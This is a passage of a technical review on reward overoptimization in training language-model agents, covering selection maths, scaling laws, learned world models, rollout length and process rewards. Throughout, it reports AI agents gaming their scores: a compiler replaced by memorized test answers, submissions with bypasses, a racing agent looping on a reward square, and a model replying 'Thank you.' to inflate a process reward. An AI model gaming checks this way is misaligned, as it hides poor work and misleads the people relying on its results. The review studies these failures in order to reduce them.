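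Length matters differently for errors in a learned reward, because the optimizer has more possible trajectories to choose from when trajectories are longer. With two reasonable options at each step, there are 32 possible trajectories of 5 steps and about 10¹⁵ of 50 steps. Training tries only a tiny fraction of the 50-step trajectories, but it raises the probability of those that score best, and a trajectory can score best because it is good or because the judge overrated it.

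The simplest version of this is *best-of-n* selection, where a developer generates n candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the candidates' true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the judge adds independent noise with the same standard deviation. The third column below gives the expected true quality of the chosen candidate. The fourth gives the same quantity when one candidate in a thousand is an exploit that always scores 10 and has a true quality of 0. All the figures are calculated from these assumptions.

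| Candidates | Judge's score for the chosen one | Its true quality | True quality with a rare exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

(The scores in the second column are for the case without the exploit.)

Ordinary noise makes the judge overstate the improvement by a factor of two. The gap between score and quality widens as the number of candidates grows, but the chosen candidate still keeps getting better. Selection becomes harmful only when the judge has a large error that is rare enough to go unnoticed in a small sample. A candidate that exploits the error appears in about 1% of samples of 10 and 63% of samples of 1,000.

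Longer trajectories make this worse if they increase the number of distinct candidates or the chance that any one candidate contains an exploit. They don't necessarily do either, and the exploit in *SWE-World* needed only very short trajectories.

### Overoptimization without a trajectory

Researchers first measured these effects systematically on single replies, where the task horizon is one step. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller proxy models on its labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and compared the policies' proxy and gold scores. They measured optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy's current output distribution and its initial one.

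The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the policy was being optimized for the proxy score. This is *overoptimization*. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

gold score = D(α − β log D)

where D is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The peak comes at D = exp(α/β − 1), so a proxy with a smaller β relative to α tolerates more optimization. The constants varied smoothly with the proxy's size. At a given KL divergence, reinforcement learning had produced less optimization and less overoptimization than best-of-n, but the relation between proxy and gold scores was similar for both. Larger policies gained less from optimization and ended up with about the same gap between the two scores.

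These experiments included training as well as selection, and their only trajectory was the reply itself, so a policy doesn't need a long horizon to exploit a learned reward. It doesn't need a separate reward model either. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference data. They found that the same curve related KL divergence to the policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, with half the typical error of a quadratic curve.

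The original work did not find a clean law for how much the amount of preference data matters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the policy may use, the achievable true gain scales roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The square root of K comes from the same selection problem as the table above. The best of n normal draws grows like √(2 log n), and selecting it takes a KL divergence of roughly log n. The log M term is the limit set by the data. Once K passes it, further optimization can't be expected to find better replies, though it may still find overrated ones. When data are the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion.

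The theory assumes that every reply's quality is independent of every other's, so comparisons provide no information about replies outside the dataset. Real reward models do generalize to such replies, but the law still explained 97% to 99% of the variance when Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on labels from a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

These experiments used single replies, so extending the law to trajectories is speculative, but it suggests one way that length could matter. The KL divergence of a trajectory is the sum of the expected divergences at each step. If the data support a total of log M, a longer trajectory allows less divergence per step. With 300,000 comparisons, log M is about 12.6, which would allow about 0.25 per step over 50 steps. A policy that changes by a fixed amount per step would reach that limit sooner on longer tasks.

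More recent training results suggest that the problem persists. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), policies trained against a proxy that predicted only a numerical score overoptimized it within 200 training steps of reinforcement learning. This happened on every iteration, even though updating the proxy made it agree again with the expert model it imitated. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was considerably more robust.

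### Evidence from longer tasks

Three benchmarks published in 2026 measure how often existing multi-step agents exploit a score when given the opportunity. They do not train the models further, so they do not measure how quickly training against that score would teach agents to exploit it. Their scores also come mostly from executing code, so the results are indirect evidence about learned judges.

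*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is the study most relevant to the gap between measured and real performance. It has 30 programming tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agent can see and run tests that check each feature separately. Hidden tests check whether the features work together, as the specification requires. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but their hidden scores were often much lower. The 90th percentile of the gap between visible and hidden scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program.

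The benchmark's design could also explain this pattern, without errors building up with length. Tasks under 10,000 lines have 53 visible tests on average, and tasks over 25,000 lines have 54, although the programs are about nine times as long. The number of tests per thousand lines therefore falls from roughly 10 to 1. Larger programs have many more interactions that no visible test checks, so the gap could grow even if the agent were no more inclined to exploit anything. Program size also explained little of the variation (R² was 0.21). Zhao and colleagues found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most of the gap came from features that worked separately but not together. They count this as reward hacking because the agent has raised the visible score beyond its real compliance, but much of it could equally be called incomplete work.

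They also tracked the gap as agents took more steps on a task. Each step is a whole coding session, after which an outer program chooses which version to develop further. The typical gap stayed above zero throughout, and for two of the three coding tools it rose after later steps. The largest gaps often grew too. In one run, selection on a flawed score reproduced the best-of-n problem almost exactly, without any training. The search replaced a genuine compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, with a program that had memorized answers to the visible tests and passed 97% of them but none of the hidden ones.

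However, keeping the best-scoring version had inconsistent effects. With one tool it produced that tool's largest gap, but with another it produced a higher hidden score than tree search. Adding visible tests that combined features also had mixed results, cutting the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9 but increasing it by 25 points on the compiler task. More search exposes more of a score's errors, but how much harm this does depends on what else the search finds.

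*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer runs. It gave 13 combinations of model and agent software five attempts at each of 20 projects, with time limits of 2 to 10 hours. A model-assisted audit of all 1,300 trajectories found attempts to exploit the environment or the checks in 13.8% of them. In 10.2%, the agent submitted work with a clear bypass. None of these 132 submissions earned the reward.

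The zero matters more for training than the 13.8%, because training does not reinforce an exploit that earns no reward, however long the trajectory. Before release, the benchmark's creators had used an adversarial agent to look for shortcuts. They also restricted what agents could reach during the run and kept the final checks hidden. On some tasks a model also operated the finished application and judged it, but the reward was the lower of its score and the automated tests' score, so fooling the model alone would not have helped. The audit can only find exploits that leave traces, however. Desai and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds, and the zero likewise covers only the exploits they found.

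*SWE-Marathon* can't show whether long tasks lead to more bypass attempts, because it has no short tasks for comparison. Among models with 200 task attempts each, the share of submissions with a bypass on the same tasks ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 26% for GPT-5.5.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) varied task length by linking up to seven subtasks into a chain, where each needs the output of the one before. Across 13 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, exploits were rare in chains of one or two subtasks and somewhat more common in chains of three or four. The exploit rate rose sharply at five and then leveled off.

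Longer chains would contain more exploits even if the chance per subtask stayed constant. At 2% per subtask, 2% of single subtasks and 9.6% of five-part chains would contain an exploit. But that would produce a smooth curve, whereas the observed rate jumps and then plateaus. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth subtask, the first one that the grader checks against data the agent can't see. The agent can verify its own work on the earlier subtasks. On this account, exploitation depends on the kind of step the agent has reached rather than how many came before. The sample is small, with five chains per model at each length, and the average rate of 8.1% at length five amounts to about five chains out of 65.

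Another comparison suggests a cause of exploits that has little to do with accumulating error. Thaman made the subtasks harder, with more data, tighter limits and stricter checks, but left the same opportunities to exploit them. The median honest solution grew from 12 to 23 tool calls, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models (for OpenAI's o3, from 11.8% to 19.6%). A shortcut is more attractive when the honest solution takes longer, even if the score is no less accurate. Short windows might help if they rewarded honest work sooner, but they would do so by changing the agent's incentives, not by limiting the judge's errors.

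The benchmark provides only indirect evidence about training. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the tasks in 0.6% of cases, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained mainly by reinforcement learning from the same base model, did so in 13.9%. The two models differ in all of their post-training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of optimizing a reward.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, directly compare models before and after reinforcement learning, in much simpler environments. They trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to move around small text grids, where the agent receives a visible reward and a hidden score measures how well it does what the designer wanted. Before training, all the models did badly on both measures and showed no gap between them comparable to the one that appeared after training. In one environment, the gap persisted when they gave credit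 to individual steps by comparing different actions taken from the same state.

The visible reward in these grids is a fixed rule, not a learned judge, so unfamiliar states do not make it less accurate. Its errors belong to the first term of the bound and simply add up over the trajectory. In a racing task, the agent is meant to complete laps but gets a reward for moving onto certain squares in the right direction. The 7- and 14-billion-parameter models learned to step onto one such square and back off it repeatedly. Their visible reward rose to about 22, while their hidden score ended near 0, compared with roughly 50 for an agent that completes laps. Shorter windows would not have removed this exploit, because the cycle takes only two steps.

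## How long should an agent's rollouts be inside a learned world model?

The most direct way to apply short rollouts to a language-model agent is to have a second language model simulate the environment, much as *SWE-World* does for code execution. The agent acts on the text this model returns until the task ends or the rollout reaches its limit. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) surveys these simulators under the name "text world models".

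The simulator often has to supply the reward too, because a simulated shop, for example, has no order database to check. In Word2World, a study by Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), one model outputs both the next observation and a 0 or 1 for success, so it can be wrong about either one. Varying rollout length in such a system therefore changes the agent's exposure to both kinds of error.

### Five steps on the web

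DynaWeb, which Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaWeb*, built to train web-browsing agents, is close to MBPO in design. Its world model is GPT-oss-120b, an open-weight model, fine-tuned on recorded browsing sessions. It represents each page as an accessibility tree, a text outline of the visible elements. Most clicks change only a small part of a page, so the model first describes the change and then applies it to the current outline. The agent is a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, that has already learned from demonstrations. Training works as follows:

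1. The algorithm picks a real page at random from a recorded session, which may be from the middle of a task.
2. The agent and the world model take turns for up to five steps, and stop early if the world model predicts that the task has ended.
3. A language model compares the imagined trajectory with the task and gives a reward of 1 if the agent completed it and 0 otherwise.
4. The update makes the more successful trajectories in a group more probable and gives every step in a trajectory the same credit.

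The algorithm also replaces a random half of the imagined trajectories with real expert demonstrations.

The trained agent completed 31.0% of tasks on WebArena, a benchmark that runs working copies of websites, compared with 15.8% for the agent it started from and 26.7% for the best competing method. The agent loaded real pages in these tests, so the scores reflect any harm from false things it learned in simulation.

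When Ding and colleagues varied the maximum rollout length, success peaked when rollouts averaged about 4 to 5 imagined steps. They explain that shorter rollouts don't get far enough to complete a task, while longer ones accumulate the world model's errors.

Shorter rollouts do worse in DynaWeb because it doesn't estimate the value of what comes after the last step. MBPO did well even with one-step rollouts, but it had a critic to estimate that value. In DynaWeb, a three-step rollout from the middle of a ten-step task scores 0 however well the agent acts. If every imagined rollout in a group scores 0, the agent learns nothing from comparing them.

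Ding and colleagues' accuracy figures for the world model help explain the losses at longer lengths. When an action changed only part of the current page, the predicted change matched the real one 97% of the time. About 36% of actions loaded a new page, and a judge rated roughly 12% of the predictions for those pages as completely wrong. Multiplying these two rates gives a completely wrong page on about 4% of steps.

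The table below applies that rate to a hypothetical 20-step task, assuming that the agent makes no mistakes, rollout starting points are spread evenly across the task, and errors are independent.

| Longest rollout | Rollouts that reach the end of the task | Share of those containing a badly wrong page |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 4% |
| 5 | 25% | 12% |
| 10 | 50% | 21% |
| 20 | 100% | 35% |

On these assumptions, raising the limit from 5 to 20 steps would roughly triple the number of rollouts that finish without a badly wrong page. DynaWeb still did best near 5 steps, so its errors probably do more damage than the table accounts for. One likely reason is compounding error, which the accuracy figures leave out because they measure single predictions from real pages. The reward may also become less reliable when the judge assesses pages that could not exist.

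Even with short rollouts from real pages, DynaWeb needed real trajectories. Agents trained only on simulated ones tended to do worse than the supervised agent they started from. When about 40% of the trajectories were real, success rose well above that baseline, and adding more real ones brought diminishing returns. Ding and colleagues attribute the improvement to real data correcting the world model's biases. But expert demonstrations also contain successful endings, which may be scarce in five-step rollouts, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

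### Fifty steps for a robot

In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that imagined rollouts of 50 steps produced better robot policies than rollouts of 25 or 10 on long manipulation tasks. Their system starts with a large vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. This model stays fixed and proposes 50 actions at a time. A small policy learns to correct the proposals in groups of five, using a world model that predicts a compact numerical summary of the scene.

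The fifty-step rollouts differ less from DynaWeb's than the step count suggests, because the robot's world model makes one prediction for every five actions. The three settings amount to two, five and ten predictions in a row. Fifty steps was also the longest rollout the design allowed, because the fixed model's proposals run out there. The experiment therefore shows that ten predictions were not too many, but not where the limit is.

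Much of the preference for long rollouts comes from the reward. A learned detector gives 1 when the predicted scene looks like a finished task and 0 otherwise, and training sets the value of everything after the cut-off to zero. A rollout that stops just before success therefore gets the same score as one that made no progress. Overlapping rollouts partly fix this, because a state at the end of one can be in the middle of another and receive a learned value there. Tang and colleagues also start rollouts near the end of the task and gradually move the starting points earlier, which worked better than choosing them evenly or always choosing late ones.

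A reward for partial progress can give credit to a rollout that ends before the task is complete, so it might remove the need for long rollouts. Tang and colleagues tested such a reward, using a learned predictor of how far along the task was. It did worse than the success reward, whether it replaced that reward or was added to it. They think the predictor, which learned from a small set of expert demonstrations, gave misleading scores in the states that the policy explored. If so, the progress reward made short rollouts more informative but also added its own errors.

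The world model's training also mattered. Most such models learn to predict one step from real inputs, never from their own outputs. Tang and colleagues trained theirs partly on its own predictions. The resulting policy succeeded 71.2% of the time, compared with 61.4% when the world model was trained only on single steps and the policy training was the same.

### Simulating whole episodes

Other systems simulate tasks from beginning to end. According to Li and colleagues' survey, one language model in Simia plays the user, the agent and the environment. From a few example trajectories, it generates over 90,000 artificial transitions without access to the real environment. Simia-RL, the reinforcement-learning version, reportedly beat training in the real environment on OfficeBench, a benchmark of office tasks. DreamGym also trains agents on synthesized experience.

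Training in a simulator can produce a better agent than training in the environment it imitates, even though the real environment has no prediction errors. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026), an agent that practised web search in a simulator scored 50.3%, while one that trained with a live search engine scored 45.6%.

The simulator in this comparison differed from an ordinary search engine by design. The Qwen Team can instruct it to leave answers out of search results or return incomplete information, which forces the agent to keep looking. It can also simulate a fictional world, so that the agent can't answer from memory. The Qwen Team reports that simulation with such instructions improved agents far more than simulation without them. The agent trained in simulation therefore had harder and better-designed practice as well as a different environment. A fairer test of simulation itself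 would add the same obstacles to the live search tool.

The gain probably didn't come from accurate imitation. When a judge compared the simulators' outputs with real ones, they scored lowest on search, where the larger *Qwen-AgentWorld* model got only 37.8 out of 100. In a fictional world, simulated facts can also differ from the real web without being wrong, as long as they are consistent with one another.

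The Qwen Team also trained an agent in about 4,000 simulated environments based on OpenClaw, a platform for general-purpose assistants, with episodes of up to 50 turns. The reward was based on a checklist of expected final conditions. The agent's scores rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. When a general-purpose Qwen model simulated the environments instead, the scores were 66.7 and 47.8. This suggests that simulating whole episodes can be useful if the simulator is good enough. However, the experiment did not compare episode lengths, so it is unclear whether a shorter limit would have worked better.

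The Qwen Team derived the starting conditions for these episodes, including files, accounts and installed applications, from real agent trajectories. It reports that the benefits shrink when the simulator's starting state isn't detailed enough.

### How quickly text simulators drift

Deshpande (2026), in *Masked Diffusion Language Models are Strong and Steerable Text-Based World Models*, compared how the accuracy of two kinds of simulator changes over long episodes. An autoregressive model writes its output from left to right, while a diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several passes. A program checked whether each predicted response was consistent with the state of the environment.

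| Simulator | Checks passed up to turn 5 | Checks passed after turn 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 96.8% | 91.7% |
| Autoregressive | 96.1% | 89.4% |

The failure rate rose by a factor of about 2.6 for the diffusion model and 2.7 for the autoregressive one. Both simulators got worse but were far from collapse, still passing about nine in ten checks after 25 turns.

Much of these simulators' accuracy came from ordinary code. In AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications, a program checked each tool call and selected the records to return, and the language model mostly formatted them. In ALFWorld, a text-based household game, the prompt listed the known contents of each container, including changes the agent had made. A simulator that had to track all this itself would probably drift faster. The figures for late turns may also reflect harder tasks, since only long episodes reach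 turn 26.

An inconsistent state can persist for many turns. In ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, a simulator let the agent pick up the same thermometer three times in 17 turns, although the agent was already holding it after the first. Deshpande reports that failures like this made agents' behavior collapse on some types of task, and addressed them with stricter prompts and more code.

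Word2World tested drift differently, by letting agents act in the simulator and then replaying the same actions in the real environment. Li and colleagues divided the success rate of these replays by the agents' success rate when acting directly in the real environment. With their Qwen-based simulator, the average ratio was between 0.91 and 0.96 in three text games but only 0.67 in WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

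The accuracy of single predictions did not predict these results well. The simulator reproduced the exact next observation 99% of the time in ScienceWorld and 71% of the time in TextWorld, another text game, but the replay ratios were nearly equal, at 0.91 and 0.92. Two descriptions of the same room can differ in wording without affecting what the agent should do. A developer choosing a rollout length therefore needs to know how soon the simulator makes mistakes that change the agent's decisions or the outcome.

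In WebShop, the simulator drifted mainly because it could not predict the varied search results well. When Li and colleagues started the simulation from real search results, most of the drift disappeared, and the ratio for a GPT-4o agent rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

The safe rollout length also depends on the agent's policy. A ScienceWorld simulator trained only on GPT-4o's trajectories had a ratio of 0.49 for the weaker GPT-4o-mini, whose actions were less like those in the data. Training the simulator on the same number of trajectories from four agents raised the ratio to 0.81 for GPT-4o-mini but made little difference for GPT-4o. A safe rollout length can therefore become unsafe as training changes the agent, unless the developer keeps updating the simulator.

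### What should set the limit

If the agent is rewarded only for success and has no estimate of later value, rollouts must be long enough to reach the end of the task from at least some of their starting points. They can be shorter if they start near the end, or if they bootstrap by using a value estimate in place of the steps after the cut-off. The upper limit depends on how many predictions the simulator can make before its errors affect the outcome, which varies with the environment, the policy and how much of the state is tracked by code.

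Rollouts can be limited by something other than their number of steps. In DynaWeb, nearly all of the badly wrong predictions that Ding and colleagues describe come from loading new pages. Ten small changes to one page might therefore be safer to simulate than three page loads, so limiting simulated page loads could suit this world model better than limiting steps. Frauenknecht and colleagues' disagreement threshold applies the same idea more generally.

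### Which learned part does the agent exploit?

A shorter rollout could help because it gives the agent either fewer chances to exploit false observations or fewer chances to reach states where the reward is wrong. DynaWeb reports only real-environment success in its rollout-length experiment, so the results can't distinguish between these explanations. They also don't establish that the agent exploited anything, since random errors in the simulator could make training less effective too.

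Word2World replayed agents' simulated action sequences in the real environments and found errors that an agent could exploit. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in every simulated episode, but only 69% of those action sequences succeeded in the real game. The error went the other way in ScienceWorld, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 46% of simulated episodes and 58% of replays. These gaps existed even though the agents had not trained in the simulator. Training there would tend to favor action sequences that succeed in the simulator but fail in the real environment.

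Li and colleagues also tested a mild form of selection. Before buying something in WebShop, an agent could use the simulator to predict whether the purchase would succeed, and keep shopping if the prediction was failure. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to two checks, but only to 25.6% with up to 50. GPT-4o did best with up to 50. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checking changes the agent's behavior and makes the simulator less accurate. Selection could produce the same decline, because more checks give the simulator more chances to wrongly predict success.

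The ScienceWorld experiment in Deshpande comes closest to separating the two errors. The agent trained on simulated observations, but its reward came from replaying its actions in the real game, so an action sequence that worked only in the simulator earned nothing. The simulator's prediction of the final result contradicted the real reward in 5.6% of episodes for the diffusion model and 9.4% for the autoregressive one. An agent trained on those predictions would have received some wrong rewards, but Deshpande did not run that version for comparison, and the percentages don't distinguish false successes from false failures.

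None of these studies separates exploitation of simulated dynamics from exploitation of a simulated reward. Separating them would require training the same agent on the same tasks in four runs, one for each combination of a real or simulated environment with a true or predicted reward, and comparing the return measured in training with the true return in each run. All four runs are necessary because errors in the dynamics and the reward can interact. For example, the success detector in Tang and colleagues learned from real scenes but scores predicted ones, so an error in the world model could create a scene that the detector wrongly accepts. Repeating the four runs at several rollout lengths would show whether shorter rollouts reduce exploitation of the reward as well as the dynamics, or only of the dynamics.

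## Do per-step process rewards play the role of short rollouts?

Process rewards make feedback more frequent but don't shorten the optimization horizon, so they do not by themselves play the role of short rollouts. They also give the agent more scores to exploit, and the resulting harm depends on what the scores measure and how training combines them.

### How developers score steps

People can label the steps by hand. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a scoring model on PRM800K, a dataset of mathematical solutions in which people judged whether each step is correct. Hand labels are expensive, and they suit agents less well than mathematics. *AgentPRM* (Xi, Liao and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agent's action is often neither correct nor incorrect, only more or less useful for reaching the goal.

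Developers can also estimate a step's quality from what happens afterwards. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) describes Math-Shepherd, a method for mathematics that samples several continuations from each step and marks the step as correct if enough of them reach the right answer. For an agent, each continuation requires running the environment again from the middle of a task. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, instead runs whole tasks many times and averages the returns of all the trajectories in which the same action followed the same history. Xi and colleagues avoid the extra runs by bootstrapping, which bases their scorer's target for a step partly on its own estimates for other steps. An error in one estimate can therefore spread to the others during training.

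A language model can grade each step against a written rubric, without labels or extra runs. The bug-fixing agent, for example, might earn a point for reproducing the failure before editing any code. Zhang warns that such a score is only a proxy for the step's effect on the outcome, unless someone checks it against what happens when the agent continues from that step.

Finally, simple rules can detect milestones, which gives a process reward with no learned part. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses such rules. In the household game ALFWorld, for example, a milestone occurs when the agent picks up an object or finishes heating it.

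### Finding the action that mattered

All these scores are meant to solve the *credit assignment* problem, which is to work out which actions caused a success or failure. A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), instead gives every action in an attempt the same credit, based on how the attempt's reward compares with the average for a group of attempts at the same task.

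Wang and colleagues measured the consequences on ALFWorld, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Between 39% and 47% of the attempts during GRPO training completed at least one milestone but failed the task, so they received no reward. Among actions that the agent took in the same state in several attempts, more than 40% at the peak received positive credit in one attempt and negative credit in another, depending on what the agent did later.

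The reward in this experiment was correct, since the environment gave it only when an attempt completed the task, but a single number gave too little information about individual actions. Short rollouts address a different problem, in which a learned model gives plenty of information but some of it is wrong. Replacing a correct final reward with a learned score for each step may therefore make training faster but introduce the kind of error that short rollouts were designed to contain.

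### More scores over the same horizon

When training sums the step scores, the judge's errors add up too. Dividing every score by 50 would keep the total for a 50-step task within the range of a single score, but an agent that takes more steps would still collect more points.

Process rewards make a shorter optimization horizon possible because each action has its own score, and training could credit the action for that score only. But using process rewards doesn't require limiting credit this way. Farquhar and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning, which also credits actions for later rewards, can learn multi-step exploits despite step rewards.

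Summing is less dangerous if the scores measure changes. Let Vₜ be the estimated chance of success after step t, and let the score for the step be Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁. Without discounting, the scores for a 50-step trajectory add up to

(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V₅₀ − V₄₉) = V₅₀ − V₀

All the intermediate estimates cancel. A filler step that leaves the estimate at 0.6 earns nothing, and an agent that makes progress and then undoes it loses what it gained. The racing agents in Çağatan and Zhao's grids could gain reward by stepping on and off one square because stepping off carried no penalty. With this kind of score, the agent can still exploit an error in the final estimate, much as it could exploit a single judge at the end, but it has no reason to prolong the task to collect points.

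### Adding the scores or taking the lowest

Cheng and colleagues argue that summing process rewards is the main reason they lead to reward hacking. They propose giving a trajectory the value of its worst step instead. Researchers already use this rule to select the best of many generated solutions to a problem, so the change makes training and selection use the same rule.

The table compares three ways of combining scores, using invented trajectories.

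| Trajectory | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 filler steps at 0.6 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 good steps at 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 19 good steps at 0.9 and a fatal error at 0.1 | 17.2 | 0.86 | 0.1 |

The sum ranks the filler above the good solution. The average corrects this, but the fatal error barely lowers it. Only the minimum ranks the trajectories sensibly.

For individual steps, Cheng and colleagues define the return as the lowest score from that step onwards, as long as the worst step in the trajectory has not yet passed. Every step after the worst one has a return of zero. To avoid rewriting the training code, they reweight the scores and then add them up as usual:

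rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

Here rᵢ is the original score for step i, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the steps. The temperature T controls how strongly the weights favor low scores. As T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score and the others drop to zero. With four steps at 0.9 and one at 0.2, the reweighted scores add up to about 0.67 when T is 1 and about 0.20 when T is 0.1, the value used in the main experiments.

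One of the paper's training examples shows the problem with summing scores. The model spent the first three of nine steps planning a solution to a geometry problem and the other six carrying it out, with mistakes. With summed scores, the planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps had negative returns. Stopping after the plan would have scored 2.71, more than the 2.54 for the whole attempt, so training pushed the model towards planning without solving anything. With the reweighted scores (using T = 1), all nine returns were negative, and the lowest was at the first wrong step.

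In training runs on Qwen2.5-Math models, summation led to collapse at step 25. By step 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to about 30, compared with 39.5 for the 7-billion-parameter model before training. The minimum kept training stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved version of the model scored 49.3. Training on verified final answers alone gave 48.3, and training with process rewards reached the same accuracy on one benchmark in about 30% as many steps.

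Combining process rewards with verified answers for a tenth of the problems gave the highest score, 53.3. Nearly all of the lead came from one benchmark, AMC23, and the averages over the other four are within a point of each other. Summation collapsed at step 25 with or without the verified answers.

The minimum delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. Around step 270, the true reward fell sharply while the process reward rose, as happened in every experiment that relied on process rewards alone. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues explain that the scorer scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it can give a pleasantry a high score because it has no information about whether a solution will follow.

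Using the minimum may itself encourage this kind of exploit, because a trajectory with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score. If the correct score for every step is 0.9 and the scorer adds independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected minimum is about 0.78 over 5 steps and 0.68 over 50. The minimum therefore avoids the incentive to pad trajectories that summation creates, but it favors short trajectories and so doesn't protect against exploits like the short invalid patches in *SWE-World*.

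Using the minimum also doesn't shorten the optimization horizon. If the fortieth step has the lowest score, that score determines the return of all 39 actions before it. The minimum helps by keeping the return within the range of a single step's score, so many slightly overrated steps can't add up to a large reward.

### Agents that recover from mistakes

Taking the lowest score makes sense in mathematics, where one wrong step usually makes the answer wrong, but agents can often recover from a mistake. Xi and colleagues give the example of an agent that clicks the wrong button on a website and then returns to the previous page with the back button.

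Suppose the bug-fixing agent breaks a working module at step 10, and the judge scores that step 0.2. At step 11 the agent restores the file, and it later fixes the bug. If a trajectory is scored by its minimum step score, this successful one scores 0.2, less than a trajectory of twenty filler steps scored at 0.6 each. The repair and every useful action after it get a return of zero because they come after the worst step. Adding a reward for the real outcome would restore some incentive to finish the task, but the process reward would still discourage any exploration that risks a low score.

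Scoring steps differently might reduce the problem. If the score estimates the chance of later success, a wrong click that the agent can easily undo will hardly lower it. Measuring changes in that estimate would also credit the agent for undoing the click, because that raises the chance of success again. Xi and colleagues train their scorer to predict both the estimate, which they call *promise*, and the change, which they call *progress*. Cheng and colleagues tested the minimum only on mathematics, so its effect on agents' ability to recover from mistakes is still unknown.

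### Milestones and segments

BEACON, a method by Wang and colleagues, divides each trajectory at its milestones. An action that leads to a milestone receives a reward that shrinks by 5% for every step between the two, so an action ten steps earlier receives about 60% of the full amount. Actions after the last milestone reached receive none of this reward. BEACON then compares each action's reward with the average for the same segment in other attempts that reached the same milestone, and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO credit for the whole trajectory.

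The table shows success rates on ALFWorld for two sizes of model, with tasks grouped by the length of the shortest solution.

| Shortest solution | GRPO, 1.5B | BEACON, 1.5B | GRPO, 7B | BEACON, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 steps | 76.7% | 96.8% | 84.1% | 95.1% |
| 5 to 7 steps | 73.9% | 87.0% | 79.7% | 94.9% |
| More than 7 steps | 53.5% | 92.9% | 64.7% | 90.0% |

The relative gain over GRPO was largest on the longest tasks, at 74% for the small model and 39% for the large one. The large model's gain rose steadily with task length, but the small model's fell from 26% on short tasks to 18% on medium ones. For every method, the results on the longest tasks match those on a single task type, the two-object tasks, to the decimal, so the effects of length and task type can't be separated. Each result comes from one training run and 128 evaluation episodes covering all the task types.

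BEACON also raised the small model's success rate in the other two environments, from 56.8% to 75.6% on WebShop, the simulated shop, and from 21.1% to 45.3% on ScienceWorld, the game about science experiments.

Further tests suggest that these gains came from putting rewards in the right places, not from having more of them. On ALFWorld, the small model succeeded 81.2% of the time when only the milestone actions earned the extra reward. When every action in a completed segment earned the same amount, its success rate was 71.8%, slightly below GRPO's 72.8%. Dividing trajectories at random points gave 74.2%.

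One of these tests is directly relevant to short rollouts, because the segment part of BEACON's credit stops at the next milestone and so has a shorter optimization horizon. When Wang and colleagues trained with this part alone, success on ALFWorld fell from 91.4% to 23.4%. They explain that the agent can learn actions that reach a milestone but lead to failure later. Short credit windows ignore these later consequences, and on ALFWorld the resulting harm outweighed the benefit of better feedback. On WebShop, where reaching milestones is more closely tied to completing the task, success fell less, from 75.6% to 67.9%.

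*HISR* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also rewards segments, but with learned scores. GPT-4o divides each trajectory into subgoals, and a scoring model learns to give each segment a score so that the scores add up to the trajectory's real outcome. Padding a trajectory therefore shouldn't raise its total, at least on data like the scorer's training data. But the outcome doesn't determine how to divide the total among segments, and the scorer gave 66.3% of it to late segments, which is close to an outcome reward again.

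To correct this, Lu and colleagues train another model to reconstruct each action from the rest of the trajectory, including later steps. An action counts as important if this model assigns it a higher probability than the policy did when taking it. Multiplying the segment scores by this importance shifts some of the reward towards earlier segments.

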